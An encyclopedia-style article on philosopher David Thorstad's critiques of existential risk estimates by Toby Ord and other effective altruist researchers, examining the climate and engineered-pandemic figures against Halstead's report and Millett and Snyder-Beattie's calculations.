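# Philosophers' critiques of inflated existential risk estimates at institutes funded by effective altruists

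## The estimates, the institutes and the critics

Existential risk research is the study of events that could end humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential. The field developed in the 2000s and 2010s around a handful of institutes, several of them in Oxford. Much of its money came from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Researchers in the field publish estimates of how likely such events are. One well-known book puts the chance that an engineered pandemic causes such a catastrophe within a century at 1 in 30.

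Beginning in 2022, the philosopher David Thorstad argued in a blog and in academic papers that many of these probabilities are too high or poorly supported. He wrote about climate change, pandemics and artificial intelligence. When he began, he was a research fellow at the University of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (GPI), whose donors act on probabilities like the ones he criticized.

The estimates matter to those donors because of longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. About 10^10 people are alive today, and longtermists point out that 10^30 or more could live in the future if nothing cuts it short. If 10^30 people would otherwise live, lowering the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion saves 10^21 lives in expectation, which is more than any malaria programme can save. But this calculation only works if there is a risk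 of some size to reduce and the future would be that large.

In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an October 2025 episode of the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad said that arguments for existential risk from AI had moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, perhaps billions, away from causes such as saving lives at about $5,000 each. The host Jacob Haimes's own count was lower, at roughly $180 million for AI safety in 2024, of which about $136 million came from Open Philanthropy, effective altruism's largest grant-maker.

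### Existential catastrophe and credence

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in the regions it struck, but it was not an existential catastrophe, because Europe recovered. A pandemic that left many survivors could still be one if civilization collapsed worldwide and never recovered. So an argument that an event would kill hundreds of millions of people is not enough to show that it would be an existential catastrophe.

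All the figures in this dispute are credences, or degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, even where they look like actuarial rates. Someone with a credence of 1 in 30 in an event regards odds of 29 to 1 against it as fair. An actuarial rate is based on a measured frequency. When an insurer reports that 1 in 200 people of a certain age die within a year, somebody has counted the people and the deaths, and a sceptic can count them again. Nobody can measure the frequency of existential catastrophes this way, because humanity has never had one, and if it had, there might be nobody left to count it.

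Historical records can still constrain some estimates. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher whose estimates Thorstad discusses most, uses the age of the human species to set an upper limit on natural extinction risk. If humanity had faced a 1 percent risk of extinction in every century for 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, its chance of surviving this long would have been 0.99^2000, about two in a billion. The natural risk was therefore almost certainly well below 1 percent per century. Engineered pathogens and advanced AI are too new to have a comparable record, so forecasters have to rely on argument and judgement.

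### The published figures

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe from each source of risk over the next hundred years. He was then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on power-seeking AI, meaning AI systems that aim to gain or keep control over resources, people or their own operation. He built his estimate by multiplying the probabilities of several premises.

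| Author | Source of catastrophe | Estimate | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ord | Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | next 100 years |
| Ord | Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | next 100 years |
| Ord | Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | next 100 years |
| Ord | AI whose goals conflict with human interests | 1 in 10 | next 100 years |
| Ord | Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 | next 100 years |
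| Ord | Total, including risks not listed here | 1 in 6 | next 100 years |
| Carlsmith (2021) | Power-seeking AI | about 5% | by 2070 |
| Carlsmith (2022 revision) | Power-seeking AI | above 10% | by 2070 |

AI alone makes up more than half of Ord's total, and engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks supply most of the rest. Climate change adds so little that if Thorstad is right only about climate, the total hardly changes. Ord considers engineered pandemics more than 300 times as dangerous as natural ones, so his case about disease depends almost entirely on what people might do with biotechnology.

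Ord offers these as best guesses and writes that each might easily be off by a factor of three in either direction, which would put engineered pandemics anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. Carlsmith's figures are not directly comparable with Ord's estimate for AI, since they cover a shorter period and a narrower route to disaster. Carlsmith also doubled his estimate within about a year. People should change their minds, but the revision suggests that such numbers are not firmly fixed.

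Ord was not alone in his view of biological risk. Thorstad found that leading effective altruists put the risk of existential catastrophe from biological causes by 2100 at between 1.0 and 3.3 percent. He reports this range in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, a post that Vasco Grilo copied to the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site (Grilo 2023).

### Thorstad and the Global Priorities Institute

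GPI opened in 2018 to do foundational academic research, mainly in philosophy and economics, on how to do good most effectively. It closed at the end of July 2025. Donors who take existential risk seriously, including Open Philanthropy, paid for most of its work. Thorstad joined in 2020 as a postdoctoral researcher, after a doctorate at Harvard, to work with the philosopher Hilary Greaves, GPI's former director. He says he began working on longtermism because it was part of the job, and continued because he came to think the idea was influential enough that it was important to get it right.

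GPI published several of Thorstad's papers on the subject in its working paper series. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) appeared in March as the first working paper of that year. Its abstract already refers to "pessimistically high estimates of existential risk", though its main argument concerns what would follow if those estimates were right. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) followed in July of the next year and dealt with errors in calculating the value of reducing the risk.

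Thorstad launched the blog in December 2022 and announced it to effective altruists in a forum post, *New blog*. He wrote the blog in a personal capacity and said that neither GPI nor the university shared responsibility for its views. He first called it *Ineffective Altruism*, but the title sounded much harsher than he had intended and overlapped with an older online quarrel he had not known about, so he renamed it *Reflective Altruism* within five months. He explained the change in *Blog update* (Thorstad, 2023), where he also announced that he would be an assistant professor of philosophy at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee from autumn 2023. He kept a tie to Oxford for a time, and the Bio(un)ethical podcast episode *#18 David Thorstad* introduces him as both a Vanderbilt professor and a senior research affiliate of GPI. In late 2025 he was writing a book, *Beyond Longtermism*.

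In the same update, Thorstad says that he accepts, or has sympathy for, several views he shares with the people he criticises: consequentialism (what matters about an act is its outcome), totalism (the value of a population is the sum of the wellbeing in it), the maximisation of expected value, and even fanaticism (a tiny chance of something enormously good can outweigh a certainty of something modest). Many critics of longtermism object only to one of these views. Thorstad grants them all, at least for the sake of argument, and largely disputes how probable various futures are, so longtermists can't easily answer him by saying that he has the wrong ethics.

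He does not call himself an effective altruist. When a reader suggested that he post everything to the movement's forum, he declined because he wanted some distance from its readership, but he was happy for others to do it. Other people have therefore shared many of his posts there, and effective altruists have replied to them.

### The series on exaggerated risks

Most of the case against the estimates appears in a series called "Exaggerating the risks". Part 1 is an introduction, and Parts 2 to 5 deal with climate change. Part 2 argues that Ord's climate estimate lacks support. Parts 3 to 5 use a long report by John Halstead, himself a researcher within effective altruism, to argue that there is no credible scientific basis for a large near-term existential risk from warming. They cover crop failure and heat stress, then sea level, tipping points and the climates of the distant past, and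 finally a possible runaway greenhouse effect.

Parts 6 to 8 are about Carlsmith's report. Part 7 covers instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will find the same means useful, such as power, and will pursue them.

Biology takes up Parts 9 to 17, more of the series than the other two subjects together. Thorstad explains, with some impatience, that he started with a dozen reasons why specialists in biosecurity and public health doubt that the risk is high (Parts 9 to 11) because he had found it hard to get effective altruists to tell him exactly what the threat was supposed to be. Part 12 examines estimates by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, many of them far lower than Ord's, and Part 13 Ord's own arguments. In a second update, *Blog update* (December 2024), Thorstad reported that during the year he had added a part on the philosopher William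 MacAskill, two on the claim that large language models raise biological risk, and a final part on the lessons of the subject.

At that point he planned to cover next the history of panics about technology and older predictions that had aged badly, such as the fear of self-replicating nanobots. He was less sure about returning to AI, since his academic papers already covered most of what he felt able to say. He continued the general argument about probabilities in a companion series on how effective altruists form their beliefs, which reached Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) in December.

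### Three charges against a number

Thorstad makes three different charges, and each needs different evidence.

The plainest charge is that a number is too high. Because this is a claim about the risk itself, anyone who makes it needs reasons for thinking the risk is lower. Thorstad makes it about biological risk, calling the range of 1.0 to 3.3 percent "a bit too high". The phrase is milder than his argument. An estimate that was a bit too high would fall inside the margin of error that Ord allows himself, but one of the early lessons Thorstad draws from the series is that risk estimates can be inflated by orders of magnitude.

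He gives a quick argument of this sort against Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. COVID-19 was devastating, he writes, but nobody believes that 10,000 re-runs of it would include even one existential catastrophe. In a comment on the post that Grilo shared, Steven Byrnes objected that one should instead imagine 10,000 draws from all the natural pandemics that might occur. COVID-19 killed far fewer than 5 percent of the people it infected, and the worry is about much deadlier natural pandemics. Byrnes seems right. The re-runs show that pandemics like COVID-19 contribute almost nothing to the risk, but they don't show how much the rare, deadliest ones contribute.

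Thorstad's main complaint about the same figure is that it lacks support, and this objection is stronger. Each step in Ord's argument is reasonable, but none of them yields 1 in 10,000. Ord looks at four historical pandemics and finds that societies were mostly resilient. He takes the fossil record as strong evidence against a high risk of extinction. He then observes that modern life has made people more vulnerable in some ways (they are more numerous and more connected) and less vulnerable in others (they have medicine and public health), and says that it is hard to know which effect is larger. He concludes that most of the remaining risk must come from a collapse of civilization without recovery.

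Humanity's survival record cannot settle how large the extinction risk is. A species facing an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 per century has about an 82 percent chance of lasting 2,000 centuries. At 1 in a million, the chance is 99.8 percent. These risks differ by a factor of a hundred, but survival is unsurprising under both, so it is little evidence for one over the other. A record of species dying out is even weaker evidence about the permanent collapse of a modern civilization, which is where Ord locates most of the danger.

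The remaining charge is that a claim used to support an estimate does not match the evidence for it. Ord cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 22 people and injured thousands with nerve agents, as perhaps the best example of a group that sought to destroy humanity. Thorstad replies that the cult had no such aim and that the research on it makes this clear. If Thorstad is right, Ord loses what may be his best example of people with the motive. The estimate could still be right, since other groups might have the motive. Either way, a 1 in 30 risk also requires people with the means.

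These charges are distinct, since an estimate can lack support without being too high. If a broken thermometer reads 39 degrees, the reading is worthless as evidence, but the patient's temperature may still be 39 degrees, or even 40. Thorstad is careful about this distinction in places. Ord suggests that states might try to deter their enemies by building a pathogen that could threaten everyone, and Thorstad replies that the claim may be true but that a single sentence is not enough to establish it.

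Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences on new evidence, makes the point more exact. The odds someone gives a claim after seeing evidence equal their prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. An argument that supplies no evidence either way has a ratio of 1 and should change nobody's credence. A reader who started at 1 in 30 should stay there, and so should one who started at 1 in a million. Bringing the second reader up to 1 in 30 would take a ratio of about 34,500. Showing that Ord's arguments are weak therefore gives neither reader a reason to move, and it doesn't establish which of them started in the right place.

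Thorstad needs a further premise about starting probabilities to show that the estimates are too high, not just unsupported. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, he says that the disputed claims are antecedently implausible, meaning that they deserve a low probability before anyone looks at the arguments for them. He also holds that the arguments offered are insufficient to raise that probability. Together, these premises imply a low credence. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who often defends effective altruism, replied beneath the post that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible at the outset. He finds some of Thorstad's own assumptions extreme, and he objects to treating one side's starting point as the default and placing the burden of argument on the other.

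Chappell is right that a starting point needs a defence too, and Thorstad's is stronger in some cases than in others. For biology, he can point to the specialists' doubts in Parts 9 to 11, which are reasons to start low even if Ord's reasoning has no flaws. Where he has only the observation that most dramatic claims about the future are false, someone with different instincts has little reason to start low.

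Thorstad mostly avoids the problem in his academic papers by leaving out his own probabilities. He explained in a forum comment that he does not think the papers give adequate grounds for a particular number, and that referees would rightly make him remove it. When he calls the arguments for a hypothesis inconclusive, he wants readers to decide how badly the arguments fail and what probability is left. He is more willing to give numbers to effective altruists, who expect people to state their credences. When he reviewed Carlsmith's report, he gave a probability much lower than Carlsmith's.

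## Climate change: one estimate tested against a detailed report

Thorstad began his series with climate change as a test case. He told a reader of *New blog* that he would draw lessons from Ord's climate estimate and apply them to other risks, where effective altruists were more likely to disagree with him. Climate is a sensible place to start because scientists have studied it for decades and anyone can check an estimate against a large literature.

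### How Ord arrives at 1 in 1,000

Ord dates a catastrophe from when it becomes unavoidable. If emissions this century made a catastrophe in 2300 unavoidable, his estimate would include it.

In *The Precipice*, Ord looks for ways in which warming could directly cause extinction or permanent collapse. The most extreme candidate is a runaway greenhouse effect. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and in a runaway this loop continues until the oceans boil away. In a milder version, the moist greenhouse, the warming stops earlier but still far beyond what people could survive. Ord thinks it very unlikely that burning fossil fuels could cause either, but he doesn't consider the question settled.

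Ord then considers less exotic damage at very high temperatures. According to Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, he regards 13°C of warming by 2300 as very possible and expects it to bring poorer harvests, higher seas, water shortages, more tropical disease and more acidic oceans, with heat stress the most serious effect. He argues that people could still live somewhere, not, as Shortform reports, that such warming would probably be an existential catastrophe. Even if the sea rose by hundreds of metres, most of the land would stay dry. Heat stress kills when the air is so hot and humid that sweating no longer cools the body, but even with 20°C of warming, many coastal and upland areas would never cross that threshold. Ord calls such a world a tragedy but finds it hard to see how heat stress could end humanity.

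The remaining risk comes from mechanisms nobody has thought of. Present warming may be far faster than comparable episodes in the Earth's past, so the survival of most species through those episodes is only limited evidence that we are safe now. Ord concludes that the direct risk looks very small but that he can't rule it out. His estimate of 1 in 1,000 appears two chapters later, in a table of his estimates for every risk, and he shows no calculation for it.

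Part 2 of Thorstad's series is about this missing step, and he seems right that the estimate lacks support, because "very small, but not ruled out" is as consistent with 1 in a million as with 1 in 1,000.

One reader of *New blog* thought the comparison with a detailed climate report needed a caveat. On this reading, Ord started from a prior, a general probability of human extinction before considering climate in particular, and adjusted it rather than modelling scenarios. But a prior based on humanity's survival record is too low to produce his estimate. Ord puts all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000 per century, so something about climate would have to raise the risk tenfold, and most of his chapter explains why the known dangers fall short. He could fairly answer that the natural record is a poor guide to warming this fast, but then the prior would not support his estimate either.

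### The evidence in Halstead's report

From Part 3 onwards, Thorstad relies on *Climate Change & Longtermism* (Halstead 2023), a book-length review of the science that first circulated in 2022. Halstead wrote it as research for *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's 2022 book on longtermism. Nineteen people reviewed the report, most of them academic specialists in climate, economics or conflict. Halstead helped set up a fund that has moved millions of dollars to climate charities, and he wants governments to spend more on climate change.

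Halstead starts with emissions. Climate scientists use standard scenarios called Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), in which a higher number means a stronger greenhouse effect in 2100. Many of the direst predictions are based on the worst scenario, RCP8.5. Halstead thinks current policy most likely leads to the much lower RCP4.5, with about 2.7°C of warming above pre-industrial levels. He puts the chance of 4°C at around 5 percent. The chance of 6°C once seemed to be above 10 percent, but he now puts it well below 1 percent.

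In his worst case, people burn all the recoverable fossil fuels. Warming would then most likely reach 7°C, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C. He finds it hard to construct a plausible path to this outcome, because coal extraction would have to improve greatly while clean energy progress slowed dramatically.

Thorstad takes up food in Part 3. Halstead reports that average food consumption per person should be higher than today even at 4°C, since farming will keep improving. Economic models that add up damage sector by sector put the cost of 4°C at about 5 percent of world output. Other models estimate the effect on total output directly, and some arrive at about 25 percent. Halstead distrusts these models, but even if income per person only triples this century and warming then takes away a quarter, people will still be more than twice as rich on average as they are now. Halstead stresses,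 however, that a significant fraction of people in poorer countries may end up worse off than today.

Sea level and tipping points, the subjects of Part 4, look worse. Sea level will most likely rise 75 centimetres this century, but a collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet could add about 5 metres over a hundred years and flood many large cities, especially in Asia. In models, warming of 4°C brings a 1 to 5 percent chance that the Atlantic current system that warms northern Europe collapses, and Halstead suspects that the true chance is higher. Such a collapse would probably weaken the monsoons in India and West Africa. These events could make millions of people suffer terribly, but most of the world would remain habitable.

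The distant past is also somewhat reassuring. Global temperatures have several times been more than 17°C higher than now without runaway warming that killed all life. Halstead finds no link between warmth and ecological disaster in the last 145 million years. He does find one before then, and discusses the theory that the geography and ecology at the time explain it.

In Part 5, Halstead reports that a runaway greenhouse would require at least 3,000 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide in the air, compared with about 415 ppm when he wrote. Estimates of recoverable fossil fuels range from 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon. One ppm corresponds to roughly 2.1 billion tonnes of carbon in the air, so burning 3 trillion tonnes would add about 1,400 ppm even if the oceans and forests absorbed none of it. The total would be around 1,800 ppm, so if the threshold is right, there isn't enough recoverable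 fuel to reach it.

The same arithmetic does not rule out severe warming from changes in clouds. In some models, passing 1,200 ppm changes cloud cover in a way that adds 8°C within years or decades, on top of about 5°C already reached. Getting there would take about 1.7 trillion tonnes of carbon remaining in the air, which is possible under the higher fuel estimates. This is unlikely only if Halstead is right that people will not burn that much, and a forecast of human behaviour gives less assurance than a shortage of carbon would. He thinks hundreds of millions of people might die in such a world, and acknowledges that nobody has studied its effects.

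When readers raised problems with his treatment of the moist greenhouse, Halstead agreed that he needed to revise it. He still thought Ord's estimate was too high.

### The size of the gap

Halstead gives one set of figures for extinction caused directly by warming and another for existential catastrophe caused indirectly, chiefly through a war between great powers that climate change helped to bring about.

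| Halstead's figure | Probability | How far Ord's 1 in 1,000 exceeds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct extinction, highest he can get over all time | about 1 in 100,000 | at least 2 orders of magnitude |
| Indirect existential risk, best guess | about 1 in 100,000 | 2 orders of magnitude |
| Both of these added together | about 1 in 50,000 | 1.7 orders of magnitude |
| Indirect existential risk, highest he can get | about 1 in 1,000 | no gap |

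The top row is the nearest match for Ord's figure, since Ord treats indirect effects separately, as factors that raise other risks. Even at the low end of Ord's own margin of error, a third of his estimate, the risk is 1 in 3,000, which is more than thirty times Halstead's upper figure. The match is imperfect because Halstead's direct models are about extinction, while Ord also counts a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A world that had burned its easily mined coal, for example, might struggle to industrialise again. Halstead judges the risk of direct collapse through the failure of ecosystems and farming to be minimal, but his figure of 1 in 100,000 doesn't include it.

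Thorstad concluded from this comparison that published estimates can be too high by orders of magnitude and that the evidence behind them is sometimes very slim. The comparison supports the second conclusion better than the first. Halstead examines the known mechanisms one by one and finds none that supports 1 in 1,000, so a defender of that figure has to appeal to unknown ones, a retreat that Thorstad calls regression to the inscrutable. But Halstead and Ord both have to judge how much probability to assign to the unknown. A commenter on *Climate change*, a forum post of material from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warned against relying on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, to settle this. The commenter read the IPCC as saying only that one estimate, of how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide, could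 be framed without accounting for structural uncertainty, meaning possible flaws in the models themselves. This does not show that the IPCC's overall account of climate damage allows for unknown factors.

Noah Scales also complained, in a comment on *New blog*, that Thorstad was judging one effective altruist, Ord, by the work of another, Halstead, when researchers outside the movement regard climate change as far more threatening than either of them does. The complaint has some force. Halstead shares Ord's ethics and has no motive for belittling existential risk, which is useful to Thorstad but doesn't make Halstead representative of the field.

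Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher on societal collapse, is the kind of outsider that Scales had in mind. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues (2022) argue that scientists have neglected the worst cases. They point out that the IPCC's reports have shifted towards warming of 2°C and below, and that few studies examine how climate damage could set off larger crises. If they are right, a review of the published literature will contain little about extreme outcomes partly because few people have studied them.

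Still, a scientist can think climate change is very dangerous without expecting it to end humanity. In the forum discussion *I think most climate scientists do not predict human extinction from warming*, one participant guessed that Ord's figure is much higher than the median expert's estimate of extinction risk would be. The participant also cited a 2023 study by Richards and colleagues, who estimated about 6 billion deaths from starvation by 2100 in the very unlikely event of 8 to 12°C of warming, but objected that the study assumed farmers would never move or expand their cropland. Even 6 billion deaths would leave survivors. The outside literature is therefore good reason to widen the uncertainty around Halstead's numbers, but it does not supply the argument missing for Ord's figure.

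### Indirect and cascading risks

A commenter on *Climate change problem profile*, another forum post, wrote that essentially no serious researcher claims a significant chance of direct extinction, and wanted to hear more about the indirect risks. Halstead's case is weakest on those indirect risks. He thinks the most plausible route runs from failed harvests to civil conflict and then to war between states. He reports that poverty and weak government have so far done much more than climate to cause civil wars. He can see warming adding to tension between India and Pakistan or India and China, but hardly between the United States and either China or Russia. He built a model to quantify these steps and warned readers about false precision, because there is essentially no literature on many of the inputs.

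Halstead's best guess of 1 in 100,000 looks low on his own assumptions. He cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answers imply about a 4 percent chance that AI causes human extinction this century. Suppose climate change made that outcome 1 percent more likely, raising the chance from 4 percent to 4.04 percent, perhaps because governments under strain take fewer precautions. That would add 4 in 10,000 to the total risk, or forty times his best guess. Nobody knows whether the effect is that large. But anyone who thinks the other risks are high should expect even a slight worsening of world politics to matter, and Halstead calls climate change a stressor that can raise those risks. Someone who shares Thorstad's doubts about AI and pandemics has less reason to worry about this indirect risk.

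Forum critics complained more broadly that the report never mentions systemic or cascading risks and hardly engages with the peer-reviewed research on them. A cascade is a chain of failures in which each makes the next more likely or more harmful. Kemp and colleagues give the example of a cyclone that knocks out the power just before a deadly heatwave. In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, Kemp describes early findings that the collapse of one ecosystem often triggers the collapse of others, and that larger and more complex ecosystems may collapse faster and more completely.

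Halstead replied that he had discussed such chains without using the word, and that naming them would not change his conclusions. He rejected the idea that society is so tightly connected that mild changes in climate could bring it down. He noted that deaths from weather disasters have fallen enormously over the past century, although one might have expected a cascade to be more likely in the poorer world of the 1920s. He also asked why AI and engineered weapons should not have cascading effects of their own, which would leave the order of priorities unchanged. That last reply is a good argument about where to spend money, which was his main question, but it does not help decide whether the climate figure should be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

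*The most important climate change uncertainty* points out that economic models leave out war and mass migration because these are hard to model, so the models can't estimate how likely either is. It adds that this is no reason to think the risk of collapse is very high. *Recalibrating Climate Risk* (2026), a report led by the University of Exeter that draws on climate scientists' judgement, makes the related criticism that the damage models used by governments and investors increasingly understate the danger as warming approaches 2°C. Halstead's reassuring economic figures are therefore little help in estimating the risk of indirect catastrophe, and his estimate of that risk depends almost entirely on his own judgement about war.

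### Ord's revision

In a 2018 public conversation quoted in *Does climate change deserve more attention within EA*, Ord told MacAskill that effective altruists probably did neglect climate change. He has since become less worried about the extremes. In *The Precipice Revisited*, almost four years after his book came out, he divides the problem into how much carbon people emit, how much warming it produces and how much damage the warming does.

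Ord reports good news on both emissions and climate sensitivity. Emissions are heading for a level between the lower two of the four original pathways. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. When Ord wrote the book, the IPCC gave a two-thirds chance that it lay between 1.5 and 4.5°C, which left about a 1 in 6 chance that it was higher. He says that much of the existential risk came from that possibility. In 2020 a team of scientists narrowed the two-thirds range to between 2.6 and 3.9°C. In *How much does new research inform us about existential*, a forum user immediately asked how far this should lower people's credence. The IPCC has since moved to a range of 2.5 to 4°C and considers it 95 percent likely that the value is below 5°C.

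Ord distinguishes between emissions cuts, which made the world safer, and research on climate sensitivity, which revealed that the world had been safer all along. To that extent his original estimate was too high in hindsight, though this doesn't mean it was unreasonable when he made it. He doesn't offer a new number. *Good news on climate change*, an earlier forum post on the falling odds of extreme warming, has two authors who strongly agree about the direction and relative size of the update but still disagree a fair amount about the absolute risk.

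Ord skips the third step, the damage done at a given temperature. A reader of the forum version pointed out that the news on this step is bad. In its 2022 assessment, the IPCC expected serious harm at lower temperatures than it had in 2014, roughly a degree lower for some kinds of global harm. Ord replied that this looked like a serious negative update, though he was unsure exactly what the IPCC's chart measured, and that "mixed" might better summarize the news on climate.

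The reader nevertheless expected the lower odds of extreme warming to matter more, and Halstead's figures support this. If all the existential risk comes from warming above 6°C, and such warming has a 10 percent chance, then a total risk of 1 in 1,000 implies that it would lead to permanent ruin 1 time in 100. With the chance of such warming now below 1 percent, the same total would require ruin more than 1 time in 10. Even if 5°C does the damage once expected of 6°C, the risk is still less than a tenth of what it was, because Halstead puts the chance of exceeding even 4.4°C below 1 percent, given likely trends in policy. The calculation would fail if climate policies were rolled back, or if moderate warming caused harm that the IPCC's chart leaves out, such as war.

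## Engineered pandemics: the case against a one in thirty chance

Engineered pandemics add about thirty times as much to Ord's total risk estimate as climate change does. Their share is also harder to check, because Thorstad could compare the climate estimate with Halstead's long review of the science but found nothing comparable for biology. He therefore worked in two stages. In Parts 9 to 11 of his series he gave a dozen reasons to expect a low risk, and from Part 12 onwards he asked whether effective altruists had strong enough arguments to overcome them. He disputes the whole range of estimates from 1.0 to 3.3 percent by 2100, of which Ord's 1 in 30 is the highest.

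### Reasons to expect a low risk

Several of Thorstad's reasons come from history. Pandemics have killed huge numbers of people without coming close to ending humanity. The 1918 flu killed more than 50 million, nearly 3 percent of everyone alive, and the world recovered.

Some local cases were much worse. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) lists Native American peoples whom European diseases almost wiped out. The Massachusett lost 86 percent of their population and the Western Abenaki 98 percent, after several diseases to which they had no immunity arrived together. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that a team in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting exercise held in 2022, argued that existing diseases could hardly do this again. Travel has already spread them around the world, the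 team argued, so a disaster on that scale would need a new one. This argument is reassuring about natural pandemics but much less so about engineered ones, which would be new to everybody.

The fossil record has the same limitation. Thorstad notes that disease has caused only one confirmed extinction of a mammal, a species of rat on Christmas Island, which is small and remote. That is good evidence that natural diseases rarely wipe out a species, but it is limited as evidence about diseases engineered to do so.

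Thorstad's doubts about the risk from engineered pandemics rest partly on public health. By the end of February 2020, simple measures such as keeping people apart may have reduced COVID-19 cases in Wuhan and the surrounding province of Hubei by a factor of 67. Vaccines later helped end the pandemic, the first time they had done so during a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie are less hopeful about deliberate attacks. They assume that bringing every country's health system up to minimum standards would cut deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20 percent but existential risk by only 1 percent, because attackers capable of threatening humanity would probably plan ways to get around medical treatment. They have no data for the 1 percent figure, and keeping people apart does not depend on having a treatment.

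The Soviet bioweapons programme, the most advanced that Thorstad knows of, employed 9,000 scientists at its height. He quotes a bioweapons expert who concluded that in twenty years the programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. Ord describes the scientists, stockpiles and lethal accidents but not this failure, and Thorstad is disappointed by the selection.

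Larks, a forum user, replied that the Soviets would have kept their most dangerous work the most secret, so outsiders should not change their views much based on what they can see. Moreover, the expert was judging usefulness in war. An army wants a weapon it can aim and control, and failing to make one doesn't show that nobody could make something worse for the world. Still, the Soviet case is strong evidence that money and scientists do not guarantee success, and it counts against the view that a small group could soon do what a superpower couldn't.

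Thorstad also relies heavily on papers by specialists who think others exaggerate the danger. Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who studied the risks of synthetic biology, call it a myth that terrorists want biological weapons for mass killing. They expect any attack to use crude methods and to kill far fewer people than in popular scenarios. David Sarpong and colleagues complain about alarmist headlines on do-it-yourself biology.

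### What Millett and Snyder-Beattie calculated

Thorstad devoted Part 12 to the one serious attempt at a calculation that effective altruists had published, by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, both then at the Future of Humanity Institute. They asked whether spending money to prevent human extinction from bioweapons was worthwhile. They estimated the risk by three methods and warned that the results were first guesses, useful at most for comparing orders of magnitude.

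One method was an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk, where participants' median estimate was a 2 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say the answers were probably highly subjective and unreliable.

Their next method starts from laboratory research on pathogens that could cause pandemics. A risk assessment for the US government had estimated a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance per year that an accident in such research in the United States would cause a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to include deliberate misuse, then multiply it by four because they assume that only a quarter of the research is American, which gives 0.016 to 0.8 percent a year. Finally, they assume that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would be an existential catastrophe, a number they call somewhat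 arbitrary.

The last method extrapolates from past violence using a power law, a pattern in which every tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by a constant factor. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, that factor is about 3, the square root of 10. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is 1 divided by the square root of 5 billion, or about 14 in a million. With one attack a year, and a 1 in 10 chance that such an attack leads to extinction, the risk is 1.4 in a million per year. A similar calculation for war assumes a new war every two years. About 1 war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people, biological weapons would cause the deaths in a tenth of those wars, and a tenth of these would end in extinction.

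| Method | Risk per century | How many times higher Ord's 1 in 30 is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey in 2008 (to 2100) | 1 in 50 | 1.7 |
| Pandemics from laboratory research | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 | about 400 to 20,000 |
| Power law for terrorism | about 1 in 7,000 | about 240 |
| Power law for war | 1 in 20,000 | about 670 |

Only the survey comes near Ord's figure, and it is the one method that involves no calculation. At the top of the laboratory method's range, the world should expect 0.8 pandemics of this kind per century, so about 1 in 24 of them would have to be an existential catastrophe to produce Ord's total of 1 in 30. At the bottom of the range, the chance of any such pandemic is only 1.6 percent per century, so even if every one of them ended humanity, the risk would be about half of Ord's.

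The terrorism figure may be too high. The formula treats every attack as killing at least one person, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie use a risk assessment that lists 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone. Counting only deadly attacks would lower the estimate about fortyfold, to roughly 1 in 300,000.

However, Millett and Snyder-Beattie do not offer these figures as upper limits. They say that extrapolating from history, as their models do, leaves out the main source of future risk, which is technology that could give many more people access to advanced weapons. They allow that their estimates may be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

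Thorstad concludes that many of the estimates are orders of magnitude below those of leading effective altruists, and that even these low estimates have little credible support. He may be right on both counts, but if nobody should trust the low estimates, they can't show that the high ones are wrong. They do show that the best-known calculation in the effective altruist literature doesn't support Ord's estimate.

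### Ord's chapter

In Part 13, the post Grilo shared on the forum, Thorstad searches Ord's chapter for the step that leads to the 1 in 30 estimate.

Ord begins with the speed of progress in biology. The cost of reading a genome fell by a factor of 10,000 in little over a decade, and he sees no obstacle that will stop the field soon. He then lists accidents in which pathogens escaped from laboratories, and concludes that even the highest level of laboratory security is not enough for work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic as bad as the 1918 flu "or worse". Thorstad accepts most of this but replies that nobody thinks a repeat of 1918 would end humanity. The existential risk would have to come from a worse pandemic, and Ord doesn't say how much worse or how likely. The highest death toll in the US government's thousand-page risk assessment was 80 million.

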